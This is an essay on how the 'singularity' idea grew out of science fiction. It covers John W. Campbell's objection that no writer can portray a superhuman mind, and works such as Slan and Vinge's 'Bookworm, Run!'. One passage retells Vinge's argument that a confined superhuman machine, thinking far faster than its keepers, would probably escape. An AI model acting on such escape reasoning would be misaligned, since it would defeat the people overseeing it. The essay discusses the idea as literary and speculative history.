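# Science-fiction origins of the singularity and the problem of writing superhuman characters

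## Background: Vernor Vinge, John W. Campbell and the difficulty of writing a mind greater than one's own

The American novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used "technological singularity" to mean the creation of superhuman intelligence, after which people like us can no longer understand the world. He presented the idea to general readers in a 1983 magazine essay, and its best-known version is in his 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge said the idea came to him partly through a difficulty he had in writing fiction. In the 1960s John W. Campbell, the most influential editor in American science fiction, rejected his story about a human with superhuman intelligence and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

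John W. Campbell objected that no human writer can write a character of superhuman intelligence. Vinge came to see this problem of craft as a clue about the future: if a novelist cannot imagine how a greater mind thinks, perhaps nobody can say what a world run by such minds will be like. Other writers have ignored the objection, worked around it or tried to disprove it by writing such a character.

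### Vinge and Campbell

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time. His first published story, "Apartness", appeared in the British magazine *New Worlds* in June 1965, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, and he was soon contributing fairly regularly to *Analog*, Campbell's magazine. Three of his novels later won the Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize. In the interview published as Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, he named Campbell among the writers whose stories had pointed him towards the singularity when he was young.

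Campbell (1910–1971) was a popular author before he became an editor. He sold his first stories as a teenager, took a degree in physics and, under the pen name Don A. Stuart, wrote "Who Goes There?" (1938), the source of the film *The Thing*. In September 1937 the publisher Street & Smith made him editor of *Astounding*, and he kept the job until his death. The magazine became *Analog* in 1960. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Campbell, John W, Jr*, he did more than any other individual to shape modern American science fiction.

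Campbell had more influence over the writing of the stories he published than most editors do, in good part because of money. In *The Most Powerful Force*, published in Uncanny Magazine, his biographer Alec Nevala-Lee explains that *Astounding* paid the highest rates in the field, and paid on acceptance rather than on publication. Until about 1950 the pulp magazines were the only market that mattered, and *Astounding* was the most respected of them. Campbell sought out scientists and engineers who wrote in their spare time, partly because they were more willing than professionals to revise a story to order. In February 1941 he told them in print that a short story would earn them a couple of new suits, and a novel a new car or so. He also gave writers premises for stories. In the 1950s Robert Silverberg and Randall Garrett nearly made a living by writing up ideas he had produced over lunch,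 and Isaac Asimov always gave him at least half the credit for the Three Laws of Robotics.

Campbell's power as an editor also kept writers out of the magazine. Ray Bradbury tried repeatedly to get in and failed, as Nevala-Lee recounts in an extract from his biography, published by Literary Hub as *The Man Who Made Science Fiction What It Is Today*. Campbell also refused to serialise Samuel R. Delany's novel *Nova*, which *The Father of Science Fiction* cites as an example of Campbell's insensitivity about race.

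By the time Vinge began to sell stories, *Galaxy* and *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* had been competing with Campbell for about fifteen years, and publishers were buying original science fiction as books, so Campbell could no longer keep a story out of print by himself. Vinge, a mathematics student, was also the sort of contributor Campbell liked to recruit. The refusal is therefore interesting because of the reason Campbell gave, which was about what a writer is able to do.

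### Extrapolation and hard science fiction

Campbell wanted science fiction to work rather like science. In a manifesto that SF Encyclopedia's *Definitions of SF* reprints in part, he argued that a good theory predicts phenomena nobody has yet seen, and that a good story should do the same for machines and human society. In 1947 he asked writers for "an honest effort at prophetic extrapolation from the known" (quoted in Ellis 2016). *Extrapolation and Speculation* (2014), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Science Fiction*, points out that critics have never agreed on what extrapolation covers. For Vinge's case the plainest sense is enough, which is building a fictional future by carrying present trends forward.

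Hard science fiction, the branch of the genre that takes this most seriously, tries to stay consistent with known science and to reason from it. The reviewer P. Schuyler Miller coined the term in Campbell's magazine in November 1957. Writers of hard science fiction do allow themselves faster-than-light travel and even telepathy, as SF Encyclopedia's *Hard SF* notes, but nearly all of them assume that a reasoning person can solve the problems in their stories.

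Hard science fiction extrapolates from what is known, which becomes difficult when the trend being extrapolated is intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that hard science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel this difficulty, as "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set godlike minds millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Writers committed to reasoning from the known must then either stop or break that commitment, a problem fantasy writers can ignore.

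### Weak and strong superhumanity

Superhuman intelligence means a mind that surpasses the best humans in every kind of thinking, whatever it is made of. The idea is older than the computer. In an essay on its history, which (Roughly) Daily excerpts at length, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that it needed two nineteenth-century ideas, the popular picture of evolution as a line that could continue past humanity and Francis Galton's suggestion that intelligence is a measurable quantity. Readers generally take J. D. Beresford's novel *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), about a village child with an enormous head, as the first fictional treatment. Chiang adds that some cognitive scientists now find "intelligence" too vague to be useful, which is a reason to keep the requirement that a superhuman mind surpass humans in *every* kind of thinking, not only chess or arithmetic.

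Vinge listed four ways in which such a mind might come about: a computer might "wake up", a large network might do so, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain. The last two are forms of intelligence amplification, which means raising a human's or an animal's intelligence, for example by linking its brain to a computer. Vinge thought this would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He used the term broadly, writing in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test of the time.

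Vinge drew his most useful distinction when discussing a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler to confine superhuman machines so that people could examine their output and use it safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the prisoner could think for a year in about thirty-two seconds of the masters' time, or plan an escape for thirty years in about sixteen minutes. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would get out. He called this kind of mind, human in quality but much faster, weak superhumanity.

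Strong superhumanity is a mind better in kind than ours, as a human mind is better than a dog's. Vinge illustrated this by imagining a dog whose thinking was sped up enormously, and asked whether a thousand years of canine life would yield a single human insight. He clearly expected the answer to be no. At the prisoner's speed, those thousand years would take under nine hours, and the dog would still be unable to read, because lack of time was not what had prevented it.

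The analogy shows well that speed and quality are different things. It is weaker evidence that a mind could exceed ours by as much as ours exceeds a dog's, and Vinge admitted that he found it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. He suggested one feature, which was that such minds would exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows. They could then copy and merge pieces of themselves, and the self would grow or shrink to suit the problem. He also thought that many speculations about superintelligence were implicitly based on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow the singularity.

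A novelist can write a weakly superhuman character, whose mind is like a human's but faster, by taking more time than the character does. The novelist can spend a month on an argument that the character produces in an instant, look things up, and ask a friend who knows chemistry. None of this helps with a strongly superhuman character, whose thoughts the novelist could not have had in any amount of time.

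### Thoughts, actions and results

A character needs thoughts, actions and results. Results take almost no effort to write, because the writer decides what happens in the story. If the page reads "she solved it in a second", then she did. Actions are harder, because readers want them to look as though they could lead to the result. Thoughts are the hardest, because the writer has to come up with the reasoning to write it down.

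Suppose a novelist invents Ines, the cleverest person who has ever lived, and sends her to a harbour town where two fishing fleets have fought over the same water for thirty years. The novelist can easily write that the quarrel was over by evening. The novelist can also describe Ines reading the tide tables, having lunch with a widow, moving one buoy forty metres to the west and catching the last train. The scene works fairly well as long as readers don't ask why she moved the buoy. To show how Ines chose that move, the novelist must know how to settle the dispute. If the novelist does know, then an ordinary person could have settled it, and Ines is only quicker. Otherwise, the novelist has to leave out her reasoning.

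The difficulty of writing a superhuman mind depends heavily on the story's point of view. It is greatest when that mind is the viewpoint character, because the narration has to follow its perceptions and thoughts. It nearly disappears when the plot depends on the mind but the narration never shows it directly, since the writer then has to describe only the results of its thinking.

Readers of fiction about great intelligence usually have to take that intelligence on trust, according to the survey in SF Encyclopedia's *Intelligence*, and attempts to show it have often gone badly. The hero of A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A* (1945) makes dazzling leaps of logic that are frequently incomprehensible and, on the face of it, rather silly. Detective stories have the same split between answer and reasoning, at a human scale. According to a post on the sceptics' site The NESS (2021), naming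 the murderer is no feat for Sherlock Holmes, because Arthur Conan Doyle already knew who it was. The impressive part is Holmes's reasoning, but he is a small case of weak superhumanity, because Doyle could start from the solution and work backwards to the clues, taking as long as he liked.

*Vinge law*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, states a modest form of the general rule, that a realistic character cannot be *too much* smarter than the author. This leaves room for characters somewhat smarter than their authors, and some of the best work in the genre stays within that limit. One method is to start with a character of low intelligence. In Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), a man with an intellectual disability has an operation that temporarily makes him a genius, and his diary records his rise and decline. The story is a convincing account of what a growing mind might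 feel like, but nearly all of it stays within the ordinary human range, so it leaves Campbell's objection largely unanswered.

Not everyone thinks the objection deserves this much care. James Wallace Harris, in Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), calls it silly. Campbell's magazine described space travel decades before NASA existed, Harris points out, and people who cannot imagine being a dog can still study a dog's senses and work out what it perceives. Why not show a superior human in the same way, through what it perceives and what it does about it?​

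The comparison with space travel conflates two different tasks. A writer can describe a rocket without building one that flies, but showing a character's reasoning requires the writer to produce that reasoning, or something that passes for it. Describing the character's perceptions and deeds conveys actions and results, but not thoughts. Harris's historical point is stronger. Campbell had already published many stories about superhuman intelligence, including van Vogt's *Slan*, so he cannot have believed that writers were entirely unable to address the subject.

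### Von Neumann and Good

The idea of runaway progress predates Vinge. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, so the word "singularity" may be his own. Vinge took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress, without the superhuman mind that Vinge considered the essence of the singularity.

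The British statistician I. J. Good came closer in a 1965 paper, where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, notes that Good had described the mechanism as early as 1959. Vinge told *Reason* that he did not find the 1965 paper until "probably the 1990s". He quoted it in his 1993 essay, so if he remembered correctly, he found it early in that decade, well after he had published his own version. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool.

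### The principal works, 1940–2025

- **1940:** *Slan*, a novel by A. E. van Vogt, first a serial in *Astounding*
- **1966:** "Bookworm, Run!", a story by Vinge in the March *Analog*
- **1969:** *Grimm's World*, Vinge's first novel
- **1981:** *True Names*, a novella by Vinge
- **1981:** *Golem XIV*, by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem
- **1983:** Vinge's essay on the singularity in the January issue of *Omni*
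- **1986:** *Marooned in Realtime*, a novel by Vinge
- **1991:** "Understand", a story by Ted Chiang
- **1992:** *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a novel by Vinge
- **1993:** Vinge's NASA symposium paper on the singularity
- **1999:** *A Deepness in the Sky*, Vinge's prequel to *A Fire Upon the Deep*
- **2005:** *Accelerando*, a novel by Charles Stross
- **2025:** *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues

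## Slan (1940): Campbell's earlier rule against the superhuman viewpoint

Late in 1939 A. E. van Vogt, a Canadian who had started selling stories to *Astounding* that summer, proposed a novel about a superior species emerging among ordinary humans, with a member of that species as the viewpoint character. Campbell told him it couldn't be done, and about 25 years later he gave Vinge much the same answer when he turned down his story.

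In *Man Beyond Man*, the critic Alexei Panshin quotes a letter in which Campbell described this some twenty-five years later to E. E. "Doc" Smith, who wrote the Lensman space adventures. Campbell recalled telling van Vogt that "you can't tell a superman story from the superman's viewpoint -- unless you're a superman". ("Superman" was the genre's usual word for any human of a superior kind.) Campbell added that van Vogt had pulled "a beautiful trick" and proved him "100% wrong".

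This rule is narrower than the objection Vinge remembered. It covers only the viewpoint, so a superman could still appear in a story told from another character's viewpoint. The rule's one exception was for writers who were supermen themselves. Van Vogt could not use it, so he worked around the rule by choosing as his viewpoint character a superman who had not grown up yet.

Campbell described the conversation long afterward, but his account fits what he printed in 1940. In the August 1940 issue of Astounding, he announced *Slan* as a superman story unlike any before it because "This superman is a boy". He also admitted that he was furious when van Vogt sent only three of the four parts, and that he let other manuscripts pile up once the last one arrived. The book site Editor Eric repeats a story that Campbell encouraged van Vogt to write from the superman's point of view. Both accounts may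 be true, if Campbell objected at first and encouraged him after hearing his solution.

### A superman who is nine years old

Slans are telepaths with golden tendrils in their hair, two hearts and unusual strength. Ordinary humans hate them and kill them on sight. *Slan* (van Vogt, 1946) opens with a slan mother hurrying her son, Jommy Cross, through the capital as the police close in. She reminds him that at nine he is as intelligent as a normal human of fifteen. She can sense the men in a car a block behind them. Jommy tries to sense them too, but only makes himself sweat. He also hides his fear from her. The police kill her. Jommy gets away by clinging to the bumper of a passing car, but he is shot in the side and crawls into a hole behind some packing cases.

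An ordinary novelist could write all of this. In the first chapter, Jommy thinks like a bright, exhausted child who misses his mother, and his powers are weakest while the reader is getting to know him.

Campbell turned the trick into general advice in a letter to the writer Clifford Simak, which Panshin also quotes. He conceded that the superman "can't be fully portrayed". He borrowed an old biological maxim, that each growing individual repeats the stages through which its ancestors evolved. He reasoned that a superman must therefore spend part of his youth below the level of an adult human and part level with one, before he passes out of our understanding. The writer should use those early years to win the reader's trust and sympathy, and let that trust carry over to the final stage. Biologists no longer accept the maxim in that form, but the advice requires only that a superman start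 life as a baby.

Campbell had conceded less than his letter to Smith suggests. With his method, readers believe in a grown superman because they have known him since he was small, but the writer still doesn't know what the grown superman thinks. So Campbell could admire *Slan* and, without contradicting himself, tell Vinge in the 1960s that nobody could write a superhuman character.

### How much superior thinking reaches the page

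*Slan* shows very little superhuman thinking. Van Vogt mostly gives Jommy telepathy, which works in the story as an extra sense. It gives him better information than a human would have, but he reasons about it as a human would. While clinging to a car, Jommy discovers that one of its passengers is John Petty, the head of the secret police, and overhears him thinking that he must kill a slan girl named Kathleen Layton to weaken the dictator, Kier Gray. A human eavesdropper could have learned as much if Petty had said it aloud.

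Van Vogt also describes slan intelligence in terms that keep it within human limits. According to Slanology's *Plot Summary*, part of a fan's long study of the novel, Kathleen at seventeen has the mind of a woman of thirty. Psychologists in 1940 commonly computed a child's IQ by dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by a hundred. That formula gives Jommy an IQ of about 167 and Kathleen one of about 176, and human children had scored higher. The scale also stops working in adulthood, since a woman of thirty is not much cleverer than a woman of twenty, only more experienced. Kathleen shows her superiority mainly by finding the young man who courts her childish, a judgment many human seventeen-year-olds make about their suitors.

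Van Vogt presents Jommy's education and inventions as finished results. He largely summarizes the six years Jommy spends teaching himself engineering, history and mathematics. Jommy invents "ten-point steel", a metal close to the theoretical limit of hardness, and crystals that let him control ordinary people's minds. Van Vogt gives the hardest thinking to Jommy's father, who died before the story began and who made the book's most important discovery, controlled atomic energy. The father hid his notes under the city and used hypnosis to plant directions to them in the boy's mind, so Jommy doesn't have to work out where to look.

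When the novel does show Jommy outwitting people, he uses good adventure-story tactics. Trapped by seven battle cruisers, he mounts his father's weapon in the nose of a stolen spaceship, bores a tunnel beneath a river and flies in. He can also be fooled, as he is by Joanna Hillory, who belongs to a second group of slans who have no tendrils and can't read minds but can shield their own. She lets slip through her shield the false thought that she is newly married and expecting a child. Jommy believes it and agrees that they should both lower their weapons. She then pulls another from behind her back.

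The adults of the superior species are sometimes worse. Panshin points out that the tendrilless slans on Mars suspect Jommy of being their most dangerous enemy, yet let him search their records unsupervised while he waits for an interview. Within minutes he learns that the machine supposed to have created the slans never existed, which the owners of the records had not noticed.

The most capable adult is Kier Gray, who turns out at the end to be a slan. Van Vogt never writes from Gray's viewpoint. The reader sees him through Kathleen, a telepath who grows up in his palace and finds his mind the most impenetrable she has ever met. By the time his council tries to remove him, Gray has secretly promised each councillor's seat to the commander of that councillor's private army. This is his most impressive move, but a clever human politician could have made it.

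Van Vogt had another technique for suggesting more than he could state. Panshin's *Introduction to Slan* (Easton Press, 1994) describes what van Vogt called "science-fictional sentences", each with a deliberate gap or vagueness in it. Van Vogt explained that readers had no past experience to fill the gap with, so they would have to invent something. This may well make readers feel they are near a mind they don't understand, but the feeling is the same whether or not the author has worked out anything to put in the gap.

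Panshin would probably think this is the wrong way to judge the book. He argues that earlier writers treated the superman as an absolute, whose thoughts and values lesser people could not understand by definition, while van Vogt made superiority a matter of degree. Van Vogt therefore did not need to be a perfected being to write about Jommy. The superiority he cared about was also largely moral, an ability to see past self-interest to the good of the whole. For example, Jommy kills three guards to escape from the catacombs and regrets it for years. When Petty shoots Kathleen, Jommy has him in his power but does not fire.

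This is a fair answer to Campbell if a superman is a *better* person. Writers can portray people kinder or braver than themselves because they can recognise a generous act without being generous enough to do it, but this doesn't help them portray superior reasoning. The moral case for slans as a species also looks rather weak. Franson (2001), who begins the review *Slan* by asking whether we can imagine a superman, admires the two young leads but finds the others petty, paranoid and scheming, "all too human" in Nietzsche's phrase. He suggests that van Vogt makes readers favour the slans by showing them through two likeable and persecuted young people. Campbell advised Simak to do roughly the same, although Franson regards the technique more coolly.

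Readers in 1940 seem not to have minded. *Slan* was the most popular story *Astounding* published that year.

### Ordinary narrators, and Campbell's own machines

Before *Slan*, writers usually told the story from the viewpoint of an ordinary human who observed the superhuman. A journalist narrates Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911). The title character, a child, reads his way through the library of a local landowner, Challis, and then explains his own philosophy to Challis. Beresford describes the effect on Challis but gives hardly any of the philosophy.

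Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) is also narrated by a journalist, a family friend whom the superhuman John Wainwright calls "Fido". Panshin compares narrators of this type to an adoring cocker spaniel gazing at its master, a comparison Stapledon evidently anticipated when he chose the name. Fido can report John's burglaries, business dealings and love affairs, and the island colony he founds with others of his kind. When the colonists turn to the work they consider most important, Fido tells the reader that he cannot understand it. The method is honest and always works, because the narrator's failure to understand counts as evidence of John's greatness. For the same reason, the reader cannot check that greatness, and Stapledon could have used the same device if John's great work had been nonsense.

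Campbell had used something close to this method in his own fiction, which may be why he took the rule for granted. In "The Last Evolution" (*Amazing Stories*, August 1932), invaders from outside the Solar System destroy humanity, and the thinking machines that humans built create a successor, an intelligence made of pure force, which defeats the invaders. The narrator is an obsolete machine, the last of its type, which describes its kind as poor and inefficient beside the beings they made. It thinks and talks like a conscientious engineer. Campbell shows the greater mind only through this older machine, its maker, which reports what it did and so plays the same role as Fido.

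According to SF Encyclopedia, "The Machine", which he published in *Astounding* in February 1935 as Don A. Stuart, was the first of three linked stories. It describes the runaway self-improvement that I. J. Good would set out in his 1965 paper. The people of a distant planet build thinking machines and assign one to design a better thinking machine. Its progress is slow at first but speeds up as it improves itself. By the time of the story, it has come to Earth and looked after humans for so long that they have forgotten how to do anything. It decides that this is bad for them and leaves.

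Campbell covers the thousands of years of self-improvement in a few sentences and describes none of the designs. The only superior judgment he explains is the Machine's decision to leave, which a sensible parent could have reached. In both stories the machines are well-disposed towards people and quite easy to understand. In the 1930s, then, Campbell could imagine a mind improving itself far beyond the human level, but he did not conclude, as Vinge later did, that this would make the future unknowable.

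### Brain Wave and "Flowers for Algernon"

Two stories of the 1950s make rising intelligence more central, and both start with people the reader can easily follow. In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), the Earth drifts out of a region of space that has slowed nerve signals since prehistory, and within weeks every creature with a brain becomes several times more intelligent. People walk out of dull jobs, farm animals learn to open gates, and the economy falls apart because nobody will do the work. The changed humans soon need only a word or a gesture to say what once took a paragraph, and Anderson adds the missing meaning to their dialogue for the reader.

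Anderson's filled-in version is a translation, and an intelligent person of 1954 could have thought of the meanings it supplies. The novel shows people communicating faster, but it includes no thought that requires their new intelligence. Anderson also keeps returning to Archie Brock, a farmhand with an intellectual disability whom the change raises to roughly the old human level or a little above it. Brock gives readers a character they can still understand after the physicists have become incomprehensible, and his chapters are the easiest to believe.

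Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959) comes closest to doing what Campbell told van Vogt was impossible, because Charlie Gordon writes the whole story, including the entries from his weeks as a genius. Charlie starts out far less intelligent than van Vogt's hero. His first reports are so badly spelled and so trusting that ordinary competent prose later feels like an enormous achievement. Most of the impression of genius comes from that contrast, and a reader who started in the middle would see just an articulate, rather impatient scientist.

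At his peak, Charlie discovers that artificially raised intelligence decays at a rate proportional to the size of the increase. In his diary he states the law and describes its terrible consequences for him. The mathematics that led him to it is in a separate paper, which Keyes doesn't print. Soon afterwards Charlie starts to lose his abilities, so Keyes never has to write what such a mind would have thought of next.

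## "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) and the story Campbell rejected

In 1962, during his last year of high school, Vinge planned a story about the first man to have a direct link between his mind and a computer. He recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001) that when he described the plot to his younger sister, she said it sounded pretty dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. He had included the chimpanzee only because scientists would presumably try such a device on an animal first. After her comment, he wrote the chimpanzee's story, which had an obvious ending, and put off the human's story, which he considered the important one, until he was famous.

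Campbell eventually bought "Bookworm, Run!" and ran it in *Analog* in March 1966. Vinge had hoped to be the first to write about such a link, but Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" came out in the magazine *If* in 1962, the year Vinge had his idea. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed both stories as examples of reaching the singularity through intelligence amplification.

### The chimpanzee's escape

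The story is set in 1984, in a maze of secret tunnels under northern Michigan. Norman Simmons is a chimpanzee who can talk because of surgery and does much of his thinking in an optical computer hidden elsewhere in the maze. To program the computer, the scientists who built it had to connect it to Files, the machine that holds everything the US government knows, and they accidentally left it connected.

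Norman discovers that he can remember things he has never learned, and his schoolwork suddenly improves. His teacher, the mathematician William Dunbar, takes this oddity to General Alvin Pederson, who has noticed another one. Files normally gives out about ten billion bits of information a day. Six weeks earlier the figure began to climb, first to a trillion and then to a hundred trillion, and the technicians blamed a fault. The total now comes to nearly a quadrillion bits, which is all that Files contains. (It would fit on a handful of modern hard disks.)

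Norman learns that the penalty for knowing most of what he now knows is death, so he packs his favourite books, a typewriter and a blanket, puts on orange Bermuda shorts and sets out for Canada. He crashes a light aircraft in a swamp, hitches a lift with a drunken truck driver who wants to exhibit him, and hides from the army on a roof in the town of Marquette. There he works out that the Soviet Union must have a better spy in town than the incompetent one the Americans know about. He goes to the spies for help and realises at once that they will take his secrets or kill him.

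Soldiers then fire gas into the room. The gas makes people obey any order, but it has little effect on Norman because part of his mind is somewhere else. He gets away but runs too far. Beyond about fifteen miles, the signals between his brain and his computer arrive too late for the two to work together, and his thoughts break up into missile coordinates, scraps of adventure fiction and finally strings of digits. The soldiers find him crouched and frozen at a window.

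### Why Vinge could write Norman

Norman is the viewpoint character for most of the story, and Vinge shows Norman's thoughts freely. He can do this mainly because Norman starts with only a chimpanzee's intelligence, which the device raises to roughly that of a bright child. Dunbar puts Norman's emotional maturity at that of a nine-year-old, the same age as Jommy Cross at the start of *Slan*. Norman is lazy about history, reads science fiction instead and imagines himself as Tarzan. Vinge had been a similar child about ten years earlier.

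The link to Files adds memory, which is also fairly easy to write. Dunbar explains that if Norman sees a car and wonders about its make, he will "remember" the answer within a tenth of a second. Vinge conveys this by interrupting the narration with pages from imaginary manuals, including their secrecy warnings. But if Norman wonders about differential equations, he gets a mass of text he can't follow until he studies the earlier material, as any pupil would. Dunbar thinks Norman could get from algebra well into calculus in a couple of hours. This is weak superhumanity in a single subject, which a writer who knows calculus can describe.

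Norman detects the spies partly by reasoning and partly by a hunch. He recalls that the new Soviet leaders are cleverer than the men they replaced, and that two of them are known for winning by devious means. They are losing a civil war more badly than such people should, so perhaps they are using their resources elsewhere. A human analyst could have made this argument, but it doesn't lead to a master spy in a particular apartment. Vinge covers the rest by having many small details "crystallize" into an idea that Norman holds without any specific reason. The idea is right because Vinge wrote the story that way, and Norman himself is reminded of heroes who pull their hunches out of thin air.

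With a human subject, Vinge would have had to fill that kind of gap on nearly every page. He could have written a human with a perfect memory by looking things up. But Dunbar wants the machine to make new insights possible. He says that no one can now master more than two or three fields, so most knowledge sits in storage and the insights it could lead to never occur to anyone. A story about the first amplified human would need at least a few of those insights, and Vinge would have to think of them himself. The chimpanzee's insights could be much simpler and still impress readers, who did not expect a chimpanzee to have any.

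### The general's argument

The story ends with Dunbar and Pederson arguing beside Norman's hospital bed. Dunbar expects to try the invention on a man next, and Pederson intends to stop him. Pederson points out that in under six hours an experimental animal has escaped from the most secure post in America, eluded a large force and uncovered a spy ring that the army had missed. The army caught the animal more or less by luck. A human with the same machine, he argues, might be a devil whom people could beat only by accident, "for we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". If Dunbar chose an even slightly unstable subject, Pederson says, it would mean the death or domestication of the human race.

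Pederson relies too much on the words "by definition." A cleverer opponent can still lose to someone with more soldiers, or to someone who knows of a weakness the opponent has overlooked. Norman lost because of a distance limit he had never thought to ask about. Pederson's answer is that with more time Norman would probably have worked out the limit and found an escape that avoided it.

An aide then calls with news from the captured spy's memory. In caves under the Urals, Soviet scientists have wired a dog to a computer, and the dog talks. One of the Soviet leaders plans to use the method on himself once it works reliably. Pederson sees that he can't suppress the invention and must try to get there first, though he thinks that will probably end in disaster too. He also sees that, unlike earlier inventions, this one increases people's capacity to invent. I. J. Good had described a similar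 mechanism the year before in his paper on the ultraintelligent machine, which Vinge had not read. In the last line, Pederson reflects that the world will soon be "unimaginably different".

The story also contains an invention whose effects Vinge could imagine very well, a cheap fusion generator that runs on water vapour from the air. A man named Bender invented it a few years before the action begins. Vinge borrowed the premise from a story by Randall Garrett and worked through the consequences in some detail. The power companies collapse, a depression follows, and the government rations the generators and orders builders to use plastics so that the oil industry has something to sell. In a waterfront bar, customers argue about whether all this was necessary, and Norman jumps onto the counter to defend the administration's economic policy. The economics are debatable, but working out an invention's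 consequences in this way is the ordinary method of hard science fiction, and it works. Vinge applied the same method to Dunbar's machine but got only as far as the first human subject.

### "Sorry—you can't write this story"

Vinge never wrote the sequel. In the afterword to "Bookworm, Run!" he says that he once tried "something similar", and that Campbell's letter of rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." He gives no title, plot or date. Later writers have usually assumed that the rejected story was the sequel. Damien Sullivan calls it the sequel in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (2005), a post to a science-fiction newsgroup, and quotes the letter as "You can't tell this story, and neither can anyone else". The meaning is the same, but Sullivan's wording has no authority, since Vinge seems to be the only source for the letter.

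Vinge quotes only the letter's opening, so any reasons Campbell gave are missing, though Vinge's next few lines may preserve some of them. He draws the moral that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children (as in Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom*) or in disguise (as in Campbell's own story "The Idealists"). He then adds a possibility "that John never mentioned to me", a superman who has gone senile, as in one episode of the television comedy *Quark*. That remark suggests Campbell *had* mentioned the other methods to him. If so, Campbell was giving Vinge much the same advice he had given Clifford Simak, and the letter was less discouraging than its first two sentences. The match with Campbell's known opinions is also the best reason to believe that Vinge remembered the letter correctly.

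Vinge does not date the rejection, but his account suggests that it came after the sale of "Bookworm, Run!". In his telling, his sister's remark led to the chimpanzee story, Campbell bought it, and Campbell rejected a later attempt to write a human hero.

How much of the idea came from Campbell depends on whether he rejected the other story before or after he bought "Bookworm, Run!" If he rejected it afterward, Vinge had already written General Pederson's speech about minds we can't outthink, and Campbell had read it. Campbell would then have been telling Vinge something that Pederson had already partly said. If the rejection came first, Pederson may be repeating Campbell.

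A dated copy of the letter would settle the matter. The best place to look is probably *The complete collection of the John W. Campbell letters* (Campbell and Chapdelaine, 1987), a six-reel microfilm set held at Texas A&M University. *The John W. Campbell Letters, Volume 1* (Hay, Chapdelaine and Chapdelaine, 1985), printed in an edition of 750 copies, has over 600 pages of the correspondence and an index of subjects and recipients. The second volume, *The John W. Campbell Letters with Isaac Asimov and A. E. van Vogt* (Chapdelaine, Chapdelaine and Hay, 1993), is less likely to include the letter because it covers only those two writers.

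### From a story to an abyss

In his afterword, Vinge also connects this to the singularity. He writes that in "Bookworm, Run!" he had "tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology, and found [himself] precipitated over an abyss". Writers face this problem whenever they consider creating intelligences greater than their own. When such intelligences arrive, he says, history will have reached a kind of singularity, where extrapolation fails and people need new models, and the world will pass beyond our understanding. The best a writer can do is creep up on the singularity and "hang ten at its edge". The phrase, a surfing term for riding with all ten toes over the front of the board, fits the ending of "Bookworm, Run!" rather well.

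This passage was in print by 1987, when Vinge's collection *True Names... and Other Dangers* came out. Leggiere's web page about the book, *True Names...And Other Dangers* (1998), reproduces two extracts from the passage that differ slightly from the later text. The 1987 version refers to a problem that "we face", while the later text has "writers face". If Leggiere's page is accurate, Vinge later made it clearer that he was talking about writers in that sentence.

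The clarification is useful because Vinge's argument then moves from writers to everyone. It begins with an author who can extend a trend only until it produces a greater mind. Any author who follows the same trend will meet the same limit, because more skill or effort won't raise the author's own intelligence enough. This is Campbell's objection with a reason added. Vinge then says that when the greater mind exists in reality, the *world* will be beyond us. To reach this conclusion, he must also assume that such minds will run the world, or at least change it a great deal, and that a person who can't reproduce their thinking can't understand its results.

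Pederson supplies an argument for the first assumption, since nobody in the story can prevent the machine's use and a rival who had it would win. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog post about his novels, explicitly draws a related inference that if we lack the tools to understand one superhuman person, we can't comprehend a society of them either. That sounds reasonable but doesn't necessarily follow, because economists can say useful things about a market without knowing what any particular trader is thinking. A society of greater minds might be harder to understand than one of its members, or easier in some respects.

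Sullivan disputes the second assumption. He says people often confuse the difficulty of predicting something with the impossibility of understanding it. We might understand a world superhuman minds had made, though perhaps too slowly to keep up with it, even if we could never have created or foreseen it. Most people are in this position with mathematics, where a student can spend an afternoon following a proof that took a century to find.

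The same distinction between predicting something and understanding it applies to Vinge's own illustration. He writes that Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. A dog also can't understand television, even while watching it. Since Twain could have done both and the dog can do neither, the example doesn't show what happens to someone who can't predict a thing but might follow an explanation of it. Sullivan also doubts that superhuman minds would be to people as people are to dogs. He argues that dogs are not much good at understanding even one another, so their failure to understand us may come from a general lack of ability rather than from our complexity. This is a fair reply to the analogy, though it doesn't establish that humans can understand everything.

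Vinge's phrasing also leaves open the possibility that some model would work. Saying that "new models must be applied" is milder than saying that the world will pass beyond our understanding, though he makes both claims in the same sentence.

### How much the rejection explains

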